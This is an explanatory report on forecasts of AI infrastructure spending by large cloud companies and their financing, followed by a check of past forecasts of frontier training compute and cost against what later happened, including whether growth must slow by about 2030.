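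| Forecast for 2027 | Amount | Buyers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | Everyone | AI servers, networks, chips, devices, rented computing |
| TrendForce | Over $1.5 trillion | Nine cloud companies | All capital expenditure |
| Gartner, data center systems | $1.37 trillion | Everyone | Data center equipment, AI or not |
| S&P Global Ratings | Over $1.3 trillion | Five cloud companies and SpaceX | All capital expenditure |
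| Analysts' consensus | Over $1 trillion | Five cloud companies | All capital expenditure |

Companies define capital expenditure differently. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* notes that some include finance leases in the figures they give investors and others don't. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase. When a company leases a $10 billion data center this way, its capital expenditure rises by $10 billion if it counts finance leases and by almost nothing if it doesn't, because little cash changes hands at signing. Companies' fiscal years also differ. Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May, so six months of Microsoft's fiscal 2027 and seven of Oracle's fall in 2026.

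### How forecasters arrive at their numbers

Nearly every forecast starts with company guidance. A company knows which chips it has ordered and which buildings it has started, so it can give investors a spending range for the current year. It usually makes much less specific commitments for later years. In October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent, kept its 2026 spending forecast and promised only a significant increase in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*.

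Financial analysts build a model of each company. They typically use the company's guidance for the current year and assume a growth rate, or a share of revenue, for later years. The consensus is the average of their estimates.

Market research firms also collect data on suppliers. Gartner compiles the sales of more than 1,000 vendors, and TrendForce follows shipments and component prices. Supplier data can show a surge in orders before the buyers report it, but the firms' forecasts still depend partly on the cloud companies' own guidance. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) explains that the firm raised its forecast in May because several cloud companies had just raised theirs.

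### How much of it is AI, and when it starts running

This spending pays for ordinary cloud servers, offices and, at Amazon, warehouses as well as AI, though news reports often treat all of it as AI spending. The companies do not publish how much goes to AI and how much to everything else.

By a rough estimate, AI accounts for a little over 60 percent of the $799 billion. Gartner puts worldwide spending on AI servers at $528 billion in 2026. The five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and if they buy the same share of new servers, they will spend about $375 billion on them. Computing equipment makes up roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data center, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, so adding buildings and power brings the total to $500 billion. AI's true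 share of the companies' spending could easily be 50 or 75 percent, since their share of purchases may differ from their share of existing chips.

Cloud companies often pay for equipment long before it does any computing. TrendForce gave three reasons for its October increase: advance payments to suppliers, higher server prices and component shortages. Advance payments raise spending before the equipment arrives. After delivery, a chip can take up to six months to start running, and some chips are delayed by a lack of electricity. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* reports that Microsoft had an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders it could not fill because it lacked power. Part of what the companies spend in 2027 will therefore not produce computing until 2028.

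### A record of guessing too low

Barron's compared analysts' first estimates for fiscal 2027 with those of August 2026:

| Company | Increase in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% (from $82 billion to $301 billion) |
| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |
| Simple average | 183% |

The average revision over the past decade was 33 percent. The 183 percent figure gives Oracle as much weight as Amazon, which spends several times more, so the revision to the five companies' combined total could be quite different. It also measures how much analysts changed their estimates rather than how wrong they were, since fiscal 2027 spending isn't yet known. Still, the first estimate for Alphabet was clearly bad, because the company spent more than $82 billion in 2025.

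Analysts' much shorter-term forecasts were also wrong. In late October 2025, Alphabet raised its 2025 capital spending guidance to $91–93 billion, while analysts expected $80.67 billion, according to CNA's *Mixed share reaction to megacap earnings burst, Meta droops*.

Research firms' forecasts were no better. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) was soon followed by its *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) and *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026). TrendForce added ByteDance to the group of companies it counts in the spring, so the growth rates are a fairer comparison than the totals.

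| Date of TrendForce's forecast | Total for 2026 | Growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $520 billion | 24% |
| November 2025 | $600 billion | 40% |
| February 2026 | $710 billion | 61% |
| May 2026 | $830 billion | 79% |
| October 2026 | $957 billion | 106% |

Longer-range forecasts moved just as much. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner raised its forecast of data center equipment sales in 2030 by 58 percent in a single quarter, from $1.36 trillion to $2.16 trillion. Gartner now expects sales to reach the old 2030 figure in 2027.

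Nearly all the forecasts were too low, partly because of company guidance. Guidance reflects projects that a company has already approved, and in a boom companies keep approving more. Companies also have a reason to guide low, because investors react badly to increases. Alphabet's shares fell 7 percent in July after it raised the top of its 2026 spending range from $190 billion to $205 billion. An analyst who starts from low guidance and then assumes that growth will slow makes the forecast lower still.

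In this boom, extrapolating past growth has worked better than assuming a slowdown, though assuming one is normally sensible. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that spending by the five American companies would reach $770 billion that year if it kept growing 70 percent a year, and noted that companies and analysts expected less. Spending is on course for about $800 billion, although the definitions differ slightly. Extrapolation would fail badly in a downturn because it cannot predict one.

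Forecasts were also wrong because few people foresaw how much memory would cost. An analyst could have predicted the number of servers correctly and still gotten total spending wrong. TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion outlook in May to more expensive components.

Five companies competing for the same customers all responded to the same surge in demand, so analysts' underestimates of their spending are closer to one large mistake than to five independent ones. They don't prove that analysts will always guess too low. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, 11 percent less than the $50.67 billion analysts expected, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Goldman Sachs still considered the consensus for 2027 "likely too conservative" as of August.

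### Separating price from quantity

Companies spent more in 2026 both because they bought more equipment and because they paid more for it. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* forecasts that total server revenue will grow 54 percent in 2026, while the number of servers sold will grow only about 12 percent. S&P Global (2026) gives a forecast that Quanta, a large Taiwanese server maker, will sell 20 percent more servers at a 75 percent higher average price.

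| Forecast | Revenue | Units | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All servers, 2026 (IDC) | +54% | +12% | +38% |
| Quanta's servers, 2026 (S&P Global) | +110% | +20% | +75% |
| AI servers, 2027 (TrendForce) | +92% | +36% | +41% |

Dell is an exception. Its revenue from AI servers doubled in the quarter ending in July, which the company attributed mainly to selling more of them.

A rack of new Nvidia chips costs more than an old one partly because it does more, so a rise in the average server price is not all inflation. But memory prices have certainly risen. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), contract prices for server memory rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected them to rise a further 270 percent in 2026, to about six times their mid-2025 level.

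The 68 percent in that title, memory's supposed share of the nine cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2027, is harder to believe. TrendForce's growth forecasts at the time implied total spending of about $1.4 trillion, so memory would cost these companies about $940 billion. Gartner (2026) forecast in the same month that worldwide memory sales, including memory for phones and PCs, would total a little over $1 trillion. And if computing equipment is three quarters of the cost of a data center, memory at 68 percent would leave only 7 percent for processors, networks and other equipment. Either TrendForce expects a far larger memory market than Gartner does, or its percentage is too high.

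A price index separates inflation from quantity by following the price of the same goods over time. Suppose memory makes up 20 percent of the price of an AI server in 2026 and doubles in price in 2027. TrendForce expects increases of 70 to 140 percent for the high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips, so doubling is plausible. If all other prices stay the same, the index rises from 100 to:

(0.80 × 100) + (0.20 × 200) = 120

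Applied to TrendForce's forecast for AI servers, this gives:

- Revenue grows from $479 billion to $920 billion, a factor of 1.92.
- Dividing by 1.20 removes inflation and leaves a factor of 1.60, so buyers get 60 percent more equipment at constant prices.
- The number of servers grows by a factor of 1.36. The remaining factor of 1.18 comes from better or larger servers.

The result is sensitive to memory's share of the price. If that share were 40 percent, the index would rise to 140 and buyers would get only 37 percent more equipment, so almost all of the increase in the average price would be inflation.

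Official statistics are little help. The US producer price index for servers was 99.761 in every month from October 2025 to May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. Prices are rarely that steady, especially during a memory shortage, so the figure was probably carried over from month to month. By contrast, producer prices for storage devices rose a record 32 percent in the year to June, according to Charles Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*. Federal Reserve economists also found sharp price increases for memory and other data center inputs (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

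Even at constant prices, equipment spending doesn't measure computing power, because newer chips perform more operations per dollar. Gartner's figures for AI server spending roughly double between 2025 and 2026, while the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If both are right, the cost of a given amount of computing power fell by about a fifth, even though a shortage made memory more expensive. If memory prices rise faster than chips improve, spending will grow faster than computing power.

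### Cash, debt and the fall in share prices

Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for their data centers from their own profits. Epoch AI calculated from filings through March 2026 that the five American companies' operating cash flow was growing 23 percent a year, while their cash capital expenditure was growing 70 percent. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

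It did so on schedule, at least for the four largest companies. The table combines their third-quarter figures from Finance.ua with their 2026 plans from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

| Company | Planned spending, 2026 | Spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $200 billion | Over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
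| Microsoft | $175 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $150 billion | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The cloud companies' capital spending plans total $745 billion. In April, Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* added up the companies' guidance and put the total at $725 billion at most. Microsoft's $175 billion is lower than the $190 billion TrendForce gave in May, perhaps because the two figures cover different twelve-month periods.

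These companies can be profitable even when their free cash flow is negative, because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years. But they still have to find the cash. The five American companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027, according to LaC News24. Bank of America forecasts that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027 and fall $163 billion short of covering it themselves, which means their own cash flow would pay for about 86 percent.

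*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's more alarming projection that the four largest companies would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. The spending figure looks too low. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* puts the same companies' 2026 spending at about $740 billion and reports Wall Street forecasts of more than $1 trillion for 2027. Those two years alone would use up nearly all of the $1.8 trillion, leaving almost nothing for 2028.

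Oracle has the least room to borrow. In June, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk, and many funds can't buy junk bonds. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have much stronger finances, so shareholders' patience is more likely to limit their spending.

Investors became less patient in the autumn. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter reports, more than half of it at Alphabet, whose shares fell about 13 percent. Spending was not the only cause, since Google's advertising revenue had also missed expectations. Alphabet did not cut its spending plans, but it intends to raise $85 billion by selling securities. If those include shares, a lower share price makes raising the money more expensive.

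S&P Global Ratings generally assumes that spending growth will slow and revenue will accelerate in 2028, with free cash flow recovering in 2029. Gartner is more pessimistic, and warned in October that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could lose much of its value by 2030 if investment continues at its current pace, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027*. Gartner raised its spending forecast a month later, which is consistent with its warning because companies can spend the money and still earn too little from it.

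### OpenAI's changing total

The cloud companies are building much of their new capacity for AI developers, above all OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's own total for planned spending has changed several times:

- In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data center program that The National's *AI boom adds to inflation pressure as data centre energy costs surge* (2026) puts at $500 billion.
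- By late October 2025 its infrastructure deals with Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and others came to about $1 trillion, according to CNBC figures in Reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο*.
- In November 2025 Sam Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years.
- In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030.

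The total fell by about 57 percent, from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, but the later figure covers a shorter period. The first works out to $175 billion a year. The second works out to $120 billion a year if it covers 2026 through 2030, which would make the drop in the yearly average about 31 percent. The two figures may also measure different things, since "commitments" can include agreements that never become binding, such as Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent.

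Adding any of these totals to the cloud companies' capital expenditure would count much of the same spending twice, because OpenAI's rent largely pays for the same machines. At $120 billion a year, OpenAI's spending would equal only about an eighth of what the five cloud companies expect to invest in 2027, so they will need many other customers to recover their investment.

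## Forecasts of training cost and compute checked against what happened

Nearly all forecasts of capital spending in this boom were too low. Forecasts of the compute or cost of a single training run have been too high in some cases and too low in others. The oldest were made eight years ago, which is long enough to check them.

### Three ways to forecast

The simplest method is to extend a trend. The forecaster plots the compute or cost of past models on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, fits a straight line and continues it. If a quantity starts at S and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a target T after:

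years = ln(T ÷ S) ÷ ln(g)

This takes little data, but it assumes that whatever drove the growth will carry on.

Another method is to forecast spending and FLOP per dollar separately and multiply them. This helps because budgets can jump in a year, while chips usually improve more gradually. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures for frontier language models since 2020. The match is looser than it looks because the 1.49-fold rate covers only the period since 2023, and performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

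The last method starts from limits, such as how many chips factories can make, how much power a site can draw and how much investors will lend. Forecasters can use these limits to check whether a trend can continue. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that if past growth continues, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, so a forecaster has to ask whether anyone could supply that. Forecasters can rule out a growth rate this way, but limits are much less useful for predicting how fast growth will be below them.

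### OpenAI's 2018 trend and the argument that it had to end

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in May 2018 as "AI and Compute," compared the compute used to train well-known models. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on two graphics cards in less than a week, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go. That meant doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. OpenAI aimed to estimate each model's compute to within a factor of 2 or 3, an error too small to matter much over a 300,000-fold range. OpenAI made no firm prediction, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

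The trend stopped almost at once. A 2021 forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), compared with 20,000 on the trend line. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the trend line was at about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 80 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train the model.

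Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had questioned within two months whether anyone could afford such growth for long. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, worked out the dates. At Google's rental prices, and assuming chips ran at full speed, a model on the trend line would have cost:

- $450 million at the end of 2021;
- more than the whole search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023;
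- more than the annual output of the US economy by June 2026.

Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027.

Lohn and Musser also checked the trend against chip supply. They estimated that data centers received 35 million AI chips a year, and calculated that by December 2025 one model on the trend line would need all of them for three years. They acknowledged that 35 million was probably too high. It very likely was, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024. But because compute on the trend line grows more than tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only about a year.

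Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last, but much less accurate about what would replace it. They expected progress to come from better algorithms and more specialized models, and they suspected that coordinating thousands of chips might be the main obstacle to larger runs. One of the largest models they discussed used 4,480 chips, and about two years later Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384. Compute could still grow fivefold a year even though tenfold annual growth was unsustainable. Epoch AI calculates that fivefold annual growth has raised the compute of leading language models about 10,000-fold since 2020.

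Lohn and Musser's brief also forecast that GPT-4, which they defined as a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters, would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days to train, or 7,600 chips running for a year, at a cost of about $200 million. The real model took about 243,000 petaflop/s-days and, if the leaks are right, the equivalent of 6,500 chips for a year. The forecast was close partly by luck, because the leaked design has about a tenth of the parameters they assumed and 35 times as many training tokens as their figures imply.

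### Cotra's budgets and a forecast from 2023

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast spending and FLOP per dollar separately in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy. She assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that budgets would then double every two years before leveling off at about 1 percent of US economic output. Training GPT-3 had probably cost around $4.6 million, so her 2025 figure implied a roughly 200-fold increase in five years.

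Cotra's forecast was fairly accurate. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Elon Musk's xAI released the model in July 2025. At 40 percent of the H100's peak 16-bit performance, the run would take roughly 350 million chip-hours and cost $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. The price and utilization are assumptions, but the estimate would have to be off severalfold for Cotra's figure to be a bad forecast.

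Her assumption about later growth looks too low so far. She assumed a doubling every two years, or 1.4-fold growth a year, while OpenAI's total compute spending has grown threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. But those totals include experiments and serving models, so they don't show how fast the cost of the largest training run is rising.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) came out two months before GPT-4. The most expensive training run whose cost it could estimate was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million. Its fitted trends showed costs growing 3.1-fold a year across all 124 models in the data, but only 1.6-fold a year among the 25 "large-scale" models. Extending the slower trend gave a cost of $80 million at the start of 2030. For its best guess, the report adjusted the two trends by judgment and predicted that the most expensive run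 would cost $380 million in 2025, with a 90 percent range of $55 million to $1.5 billion.

The adjusted guess was far more accurate than the large-scale trend. The forecast used amortized cost, which is usually about half the cost of renting the hardware. On that basis, GPT-4.5 cost around $195 million and Grok 4 around $350 million, both well inside the forecast range. Over four years before 2030, Grok 4 had already cost more than four times what the large-scale trend predicted for that year.

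Following Cotra, the report forecast that growth in training costs would slow. It projected that the cost of the largest training run would reach 1 percent of US output ($233 billion) in 2040, or in 2032 if costs kept rising at the faster of the two rates.

### The billion-dollar run

In 2024 Cottier and colleagues predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They began with their $40 million amortized estimate for GPT-4's final run and extended the growth rate they had measured since 2016, 2.4-fold a year. A billion dollars is 25 times $40 million, so:

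ln(25) ÷ ln(2.4) ≈ 3.7 years

Counting from March 2023, that gives November 2026. Cottier and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9 for the growth rate, and an earlier version of the study gave a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The starting cost is also uncertain, with a range of $12 million to $160 million.

| Starting cost, March 2023 | Growth per year | Reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
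| $40 million | 2.4-fold | November 2026 |
| $40 million | 2.0-fold | November 2027 |
| $40 million | 2.9-fold | March 2026 |
| $40 million | 3.1-fold | January 2026 |
| $12 million | 2.4-fold | April 2028 |
| $160 million | 2.4-fold | April 2025 |

Uncertainty about GPT-4's cost shifts the forecast date by three years, more than uncertainty about the growth rate does. A published interval for the growth rate alone therefore makes the forecast look more precise than it is.

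The extrapolation also applies a growth factor of 2.4, which describes the average of models that ranked among the ten largest when they appeared, to the $40 million cost of the single most expensive one. This works only if the highest cost stays the same multiple of the average.

The forecast stayed close to estimated costs through mid-2025. Doubling the trend's figures to convert them to rental costs gives about $445 million for February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, and about $610 million for July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. The estimated rental costs for the two models are $390 million and $700 million, respectively. These estimates are imprecise, but both are much closer to 2.4-fold annual growth than to the 3.5-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's newer figures, which would have put Grok 4 at well over $1 billion.

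Dario Amodei's forecast was more aggressive. According to Cottier and colleagues, he said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024. The most expensive known run from that year, GPT-4.5's, probably cost less than half that.

There is no training cost estimate for late 2026, so forecasts can only be compared with company accounts. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter. If two thirds of that went to research, as in the first half of the year, and final training runs took 10 to 23 percent of research compute, as at the three companies Epoch AI studied, Anthropic spent between $0.7 billion and $1.5 billion on final runs that quarter. Renting the compute for a run with an amortized cost of $1 billion would cost about $2 billion. Anthropic could spend that much on a run lasting several months, but the accounts don't show that such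 a run has happened.

### Two forecasts from 2025

AI 2027, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a compute forecast that combined chip production with chip improvements. In the forecast, the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, and the leading company's share rises from 5–10 percent to 15–20 percent.

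Both parts of the forecast are on course. At 2.25-fold annual growth, the stock would have reached 18 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts about 20 million chips sold. The forecast implies 41 million at the end of 2026, compared with roughly 45 million if sales have kept growing at their recent pace. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

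The scenario was less accurate about single training runs. Its fictional leading company had trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025, twice as much as Grok 4 used. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is an open forecasting question on whether anyone will pass that mark before June 2027.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) tried to predict a count. In May 2025 it projected that about 30 models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, California's and New York's threshold, by the start of 2027. The only one it could point to when its data ended was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. The projection has three steps:

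- It forecasts the largest run from spending on the biggest cluster, FLOP/s per dollar and the length of the run.
- It spreads other models out below the largest one in the same pattern as in the past, adjusted for how many developers are near the front.
- It multiplies by the expected number of notable models a year.

An alternative low scenario gave about 10 models. It assumed that spending would level off after the clusters already under construction were finished, and that only one or two developers would keep up. A high scenario, in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon, gave about 80. Cloud companies' spending has clearly not leveled off as the low scenario assumed, but that doesn't necessarily rule out its count of about 10 models.

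The forecast comes due in less than a month and will be hard to score, because developers rarely disclose their compute and Epoch AI's method of estimating it from test scores doesn't work for reasoning models. The result also depends on how models are counted. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model because R1 started from V3, so a company that releases five versions of one large base model adds one to the total. Money was not an obstacle to the training itself, since thirty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $5.3 billion in rented compute at $2.50 per H100-hour, less than Anthropic alone spent on research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

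The same projection puts more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030, so Epoch AI suggests that regulators will have to raise their thresholds or handle many models. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

### How the choice of models bends a trend

OpenAI's 2018 trend line covered five years and ended at AlphaGo Zero, which used an extraordinary amount of compute for its time. This one model could have raised the growth estimate considerably. If a typical leading model of late 2017 had used a tenth as much, the increase since AlexNet would be 30,000-fold instead of 300,000-fold, the doubling time would be 4.1 months instead of 3.4, and annual growth would be about 7.6-fold instead of 11.5-fold.

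An outlier at the start has the opposite effect. The large-scale trend of 2023 began in late 2015, so AlphaGo Zero and related models fell near the beginning and made later growth look slower. Epoch AI pointed this out at the time, adding that the slow trend could not last because, if it had continued, ordinary models would soon have overtaken the large ones.

A better rule is to take the largest few models at each date. Epoch AI found no significant difference in growth between the top 5, 10 and 15. Even so, published rates range from 4.1-fold a year for notable models since 2010 to fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. Over four years, those rates compound to increases of about 280-fold and 625-fold.

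Secrecy now makes the trend harder to measure than it used to be. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 3.9-fold a year. If nobody had trained anything larger by December 2026, growth since GPT-4 would have dropped to 2.3-fold a year. It is more likely that developers have done larger runs without disclosing the figures, since the leading labs have several times as many chips as they did in mid-2025. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models released after early 2025. The fivefold trend is therefore well established for 2020 to 2025, but applying it to the present is increasingly a guess.

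The final training run has also become a worse measure of how developers use their chips. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it was getting better returns from post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than GPT-5. If developers keep finding better uses for chips than a single enormous training run, a forecast of the largest run can be wrong even when the forecast of total compute is right.

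Developers that move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning also tend to get fewer FLOP for the same rent, so a trend in FLOP understates their spending.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI split the growth in final runs' compute since 2018 into three sources:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
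| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold, a little below the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. The figures differ because developers disclose different details for different models, so each rate comes from a different subset of models. Utilization seems to have risen about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had usable figures.

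Training runs cannot keep getting longer. GPT-4's run lasted about 95 days in 2022. If run length kept growing 1.53-fold a year, a comparable run in 2026 would take about 520 days. Few developers would want to wait that long, because a competitor that started a year later with better chips and methods could overtake them before the run finished. GPT-4.5's run in 2024 took an estimated 90 to 165 days, already less than the 220 days the trend would suggest.

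Epoch AI thinks the end of this trend toward longer training runs could slow growth in training compute after 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 4.2-fold to 2.7-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, including by spreading a run across several data centers, but their spending on chips would then rise faster.

### Must growth slow by about 2030?

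Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is certain that training compute will keep growing at this pace. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, he counts a trillion-fold increase since 2010, or about 6.3-fold a year over 15 years, and expects hardware and software advances to sustain it. But OpenAI's trend also fit past data very well, and Microsoft has a financial interest in the forecast because it sells computing.

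In May 2026, Epoch AI made the best case for a slowdown. Leading developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock about tripled in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating compute. If they started from 20 percent and kept quadrupling while the world's stock tripled each year, their share would reach about 80 percent within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for new chip sales, they would reach 80 percent in about three years, around the end of 2028. Google and Meta also want chips, so the two companies would hit a limit even sooner.

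After that, developers could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. To keep quadrupling their compute with chips that give 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, the industry would have to spend 2.7 times as much every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, a figure Epoch AI considers plausible, spending would have to reach:

- $2.7 trillion in 2028;
- $7.2 trillion in 2029;
- $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of what the US economy now produces in a year.

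Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Forecasters should therefore expect fourfold growth to slow unless they also expect that economic speedup.

The size of single data centers already suggests slower growth in training compute. The largest one Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, a little over twofold growth a year. Training across several sites could avoid this limit, but moving data between them would add delay.

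People disagree more about whether money will run out first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that it won't in the near term. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and outside investors have since committed almost that much in debt. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, and $15.2 billion for five data centers. Anthropic needed little cash of its own because the lenders wanted its promise to pay rent for years.

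But the lenders also wanted other companies to share the risk. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, guarantees most of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google supports the data center leases. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75 percent interest. Lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee, asked for 8.5 percent, partly because they are also last in line for repayment. The case shows that investors will lend to a young AI company on a large scale when its suppliers share the risk, but it doesn't show that they will do so without that support.

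The other difficulty is scale. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way through 2028, which would take about $690 billion at the price of the first deal. The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is replacing chips as the main bottleneck. It cites a projection of demand for 156 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, which would require nearly $7 trillion. Epoch AI was also writing in August 2026, before four cloud companies lost almost $900 billion in market value.

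The two positions are compatible if they apply to different periods. Lenders have probably committed enough money to sustain rapid growth through 2027, but limits on chip supply and spending become hard to avoid between 2028 and 2030. Computing power could keep growing even during a slowdown. If spending stayed flat at $1 trillion a year, companies would still add to their stock of chips as long as they bought more than they retired, and each year's chips would be better than the last.
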